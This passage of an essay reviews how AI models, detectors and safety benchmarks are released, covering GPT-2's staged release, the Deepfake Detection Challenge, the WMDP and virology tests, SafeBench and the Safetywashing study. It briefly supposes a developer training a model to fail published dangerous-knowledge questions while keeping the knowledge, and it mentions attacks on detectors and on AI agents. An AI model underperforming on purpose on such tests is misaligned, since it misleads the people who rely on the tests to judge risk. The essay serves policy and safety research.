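Students reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two Brown University students published theirs in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and three months before its last release. OpenAI had tried to track such efforts but mostly failed, because researchers keep unfinished work private. It therefore had to choose its release dates without knowing how long a delay would remain useful.

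OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had the skill to carry it out. The discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would miss a government or a well-organised criminal group. The lack of visible misuse also does not show that the delay worked, since GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. That explanation seems more likely, because little visible misuse followed the release of the 355 and 774 million parameter versions either.

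Later writers have mostly judged staged release in general rather than this one delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) said the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that staged release had provoked debate but still had supporters, and that nobody had settled how long the stages should last. It cited Stable Diffusion as a staged release that failed. Stability AI first offered the image generator through a website in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days afterwards. Giving outsiders early access makes such leaks more likely, so a developer has to weigh the benefit of each extra tester against the risk of losing control of the release schedule.

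### A million dollars for spotting deepfakes

Facebook used "deepfake" to mean a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. By 2019 anyone with a good home computer could make one using free software. That September, Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with $1 million in prizes for programs that could tell deepfakes from real videos.

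Entrants had to request the data and accept terms of use, according to *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019). The contest opened on Kaggle in December with about 119,000 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. Facebook had paid 3,426 actors who agreed to let it alter their faces, and used 960 of these actors. Earlier collections had mostly used faces taken from the internet without permission. Facebook told entrants little about how it had made the fakes, because a real forger would not disclose those methods.

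*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes two test sets that entrants never saw. The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of actors. The final ranking used 10,000 clips, half showing actors and half taken from the internet.

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best program on the leaderboard was right 82.56 per cent of the time. On the final test, the best score among the 2,114 teams was 65.18 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 50. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the leaderboard, and the runner-up had been 37th, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

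The contest ranked programs by log loss, which NanoGPT speedrunners also use. Here it was calculated from the probability that a program gave to the right answer (real or fake) for each video. Answering "50 per cent" every time gives a loss of 0.69, and about 40 per cent of submissions did worse than that. Seferbekov's loss was 0.198 on the videos of actors, which corresponds to a typical probability of 82 per cent for the right answer, and 0.661 on the internet videos, which corresponds to 52 per cent. Nearly all the difficulty was therefore in the internet videos, and a contest that tested only on its own actors would have made detection look almost solved.

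Some people took away the higher figure anyway. VentureBeat reported that Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters "the winning models were 82% accurate". Facebook added to the confusion by calling the same two figures "accuracy" in one place and "average precision", a different measure, in another. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* said it was unclear how to interpret some of the main results.

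Even a much better detector would struggle on a real website. Suppose that one video in a million is a deepfake, and that a program catches 90 per cent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine videos. Among ten million uploads it would catch nine of the ten deepfakes and also flag about 100,000 genuine videos. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted precision:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

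TP is the number of fakes a program catches, FP is the number of genuine videos it wrongly flags, and α is how many times higher the ratio of genuine videos to fakes is in real traffic than in the test. With α set to only 100, the leading programs' precision fell steeply as they were set to catch more fakes.

### Who should have the detectors?

A forger can use a published detector to keep adjusting a fake until it passes. The Partnership on AI had set up a committee to advise on the contest, with members from the BBC, *The New York Times*, Facebook, Microsoft and the human rights group WITNESS. Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* says it helped shape the scoring and the rules on access to entrants' models. In *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, Leibowicz (2020) reports the committee's advice that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups needed more access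 to detection tools, but that the tools had to be kept from people making malicious fakes.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes the Partnership's proposal to release code in stages. Organisers would give the code to chosen users immediately, publish the research papers, and release the code to everyone 6 to 12 months later. They would also have people attack the detectors first to find weaknesses.

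Facebook followed the second suggestion. After the contest, teams from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to fool the winning programs before their release. But the teams then presented their methods at a public workshop, so forgers could learn from them too.

Facebook did not follow the proposed delay. It planned an open-source release of the winning models. By June 2020, less than three months after entries closed, Dolhansky and colleagues had listed web pages for the code of all five winners. One winner was NTechLab, the Russian company that had won two of NIST's face recognition prizes. Facebook also published the half of the hidden test that consisted of videos of actors.

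The early release probably did little harm, since detectors this weak on internet videos posed little threat to forgers. A more accurate detector would be more useful to journalists, but there would also be more reason to withhold it. A sponsor could therefore base the length of any delay on the score on the hidden test. Delay also has limits. DeepMind held back AlphaFold 3's code for six months, and by then well-funded groups had built equivalents.

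Facebook's plan to release 38.5 days of original footage from the contest against fakes raised a further problem. Meta AI said the footage would help researchers develop "new generation and detection methods", so its stated uses included making better fakes.

The team All Faces Are Real was ranked first but lost its place and its prize under a rule that protected people in the training data. The team had used outside data that included faces from YouTube videos. Synced (2020) reports that Facebook thought some of the material infringed other people's rights, while the team said the videos carried a licence that allowed commercial use. The contest's rules therefore reduced one kind of harm, the use of people's faces without permission.

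Other researchers soon reused the data. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) tested a different detection approach on it about seven months after the contest results came out. Without the contest, companies would still have built detectors. Facebook already had one, and all the winners adapted EfficientNet, an image recognition network that anyone could download. The data would have been harder to replace, because Facebook used more than 800 graphics processors to make the fakes and no earlier collection was a tenth as large.

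Later contests have kept the hidden test and made it harder. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest that degraded its images in ways entrants could not predict and gave them only 24 hours to run the final test. A 2024 contest with about $137,000 in prizes encouraged entrants to make their methods open source. According to Biometric Update, its winning team on still images was right 97 per cent of the time. The test material differed from that used in 2020, so this figure does not measure how far detection has improved since then.

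### Two tests of dangerous knowledge

Detectors are meant to be used, so keeping them secret defeats part of their purpose. By contrast, only people who test AI models need a test of what a model knows about biological weapons. Two such tests illustrate opposite approaches to publication.

| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,157, of which 1,520 concern biology | 279, of which 172 need images |
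| Subject | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks | Practical laboratory work with viruses |
| Publication | Public, after filtering | Largely withheld |
| Point of comparison | Guessing scores 25% | Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions |

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark* because AI companies and governments kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, which made it hard for anyone else to develop safeguards. To try to make publication safe, they used proxy questions, which cover knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. DECREE similarly gave DARPA's hacking machines a stand-in for real software.

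Li and colleagues filtered the questions in stages. Experts removed any they considered sensitive, then two more experts checked each remaining question in biology and chemistry. Lawyers also reviewed the collection under US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

The filtering removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. They used it to check a form of unlearning, altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Their method lowered one small model's score on the public biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Scores on the private questions were similar to those on the public ones before and after unlearning, so the safer questions seem to be a fair substitute for the dangerous ones.

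This is a clever solution to the problem of publishing a dangerous test, but the evidence for it is limited. Li and colleagues tried one method on two models, and nobody without the private questions can repeat the check. The method also removed harmless knowledge of introductory virology, and it did not stop people with a model's weights from teaching the model the removed material again.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has failed. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test's questions could be misused but exclude openly hazardous material. Beam's developers tested the language model on the 107 questions that need no images. They say it is among the best-performing models, but that this result does not apply to the full test.

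### What secrecy protects

Secrecy keeps the answers from would-be attackers. This matters more for practical troubleshooting than for textbook facts, because an attacker can look up a fact but may have nobody to ask why an experiment went wrong. The benefit is smaller if the questions already leave out the most hazardous material.

Secrecy also keeps the test useful, as it does for ARC Prize's private puzzles. A developer might cheat on a test of dangerous knowledge by training a model to fail the published questions while keeping its other knowledge. Li and colleagues' 122 private questions offer some protection against this. Secrecy also prevents people from training models on the questions, as developers did with the mathematics problems that Numina published.

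The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the questions. Experts may have scored 21.1 per cent on the virology test because it is extremely hard, because its questions fall outside most experts' specialities, or because some of its official answers are wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which makes the last explanation less likely. But someone who reads only the score cannot tell which explanation is right, and a government might restrict a model because of that score.

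Secrecy also slows work on safeguards. A university group can download WMDP and test a new unlearning method the same day, but for a withheld test it must first persuade the owners to share the questions or run the test for it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish filtered questions for routine research, keep the sensitive ones private, and let several independent experts inspect the private set. Organizers of contests that pay people to find ways around a model's safeguards face a similar choice, and they often require entrants to keep successful methods confidential.

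### Paying for better safety tests

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that also led the work on WMDP, opened a competition called SafeBench in March 2024. It rewarded people for creating new benchmarks that measure or reduce risks from AI, rather than for scoring highly on a benchmark. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. It received nearly a hundred entries, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, and the judges chose eight winners in April 2025.

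*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public list of competitions, summarises the criteria. A benchmark had to assess safety clearly, register small improvements, be easy to run, be suitably difficult and come with code. Progress on it also had to be beneficial. This last requirement comes closest to a safety criterion, but the criteria do not cover whether developers could raise their scores simply by building more capable models.

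SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data by default, but if a benchmark concerned a dangerous capability, the organisers would decide case by case whether to publish its data. This is more flexible than ARC Prize's rule that everyone must publish before scoring, and it depends entirely on the organisers' judgement.

One first-prize winner was AgentDojo, from Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich. According to Invariant Labs, it measures both how useful an AI agent is and how well it resists attacks. Measuring both prevents an agent from getting a good overall result by refusing every task. It also lets a developer improve half of the result by making the agent more capable.

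Another winner, named in Maxim AI's *SafeBench 2025's top picks* (2025), was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents. Developers and governments can use such a test to learn that a model has become dangerous, but developers could also use the exercises to train a model to hack. Judges who ask whether progress on such a benchmark would be beneficial need to specify whose progress they mean, because the score rises when models get better at hacking, but the benefit comes from knowing that they have.

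### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In July 2024, while SafeBench was still accepting entries, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities published *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which gives a way to test whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

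They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Finally, they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

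ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

*n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the two orders were identical, and −100 per cent that one was the reverse of the other.

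| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
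| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Several safety benchmarks therefore correlated with capability as strongly as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

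A prize's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. A prize for better calibration could therefore reward either safety work or general progress, depending on which measure it uses.

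A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. Researchers can use TruthfulQA, for example, to compare two training methods on the same model, where capability stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues reply that developers tend to ignore such conditions once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. A low correlation is also not enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

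WMDP shows a further limit of the method. Its score has a strong negative correlation with general capability because more capable models know more hazardous material, so a developer cannot improve the score by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on WMDP, consider this a strength. But the same correlation means that a model's general ability predicts most of its place in the WMDP ranking. The benchmark is therefore more useful for checking whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge than for identifying which models have it.

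### Proposals for safety conditions in contest rules

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A sponsor like SafeBench could make this a condition of payment, and the organisers could calculate the figure themselves because entrants already supply working code. This would identify benchmarks that only measure capability under another name, but a sponsor would still need a separate rule on releasing dangerous exercises.

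The Partnership on AI's 2020 advice for contests that produce working tools remains unusually specific. Besides delayed release and attacks on the winning programs, the Partnership proposed spending some of the prize money on making tools easy to use and rewarding programs that show which part of a video looks fake. These proposals would direct money towards the journalists and fact-checkers the tools are supposed to help. The Deepfake Detection Challenge ranked entrants by log loss alone, so the ranking gave them no incentive to make their programs usable in a newsroom.

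Someone also has to decide who gets early access. OpenAI negotiated separately with each GPT-2 research group, which took a lot of work. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, similar to how geneticists already share some of their data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers, because a tester who depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Such a board could serve many contests, including small ones that cannot afford their own security experts.

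Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these conditions reduces misuse, or how many entrants they would deter. A sponsor could start with the second question, which is much easier to measure. It could randomly assign entrants to immediate or delayed publication, as Boudreau and Lakhani did with disclosure during a contest, and compare how many people take part and how well they do.
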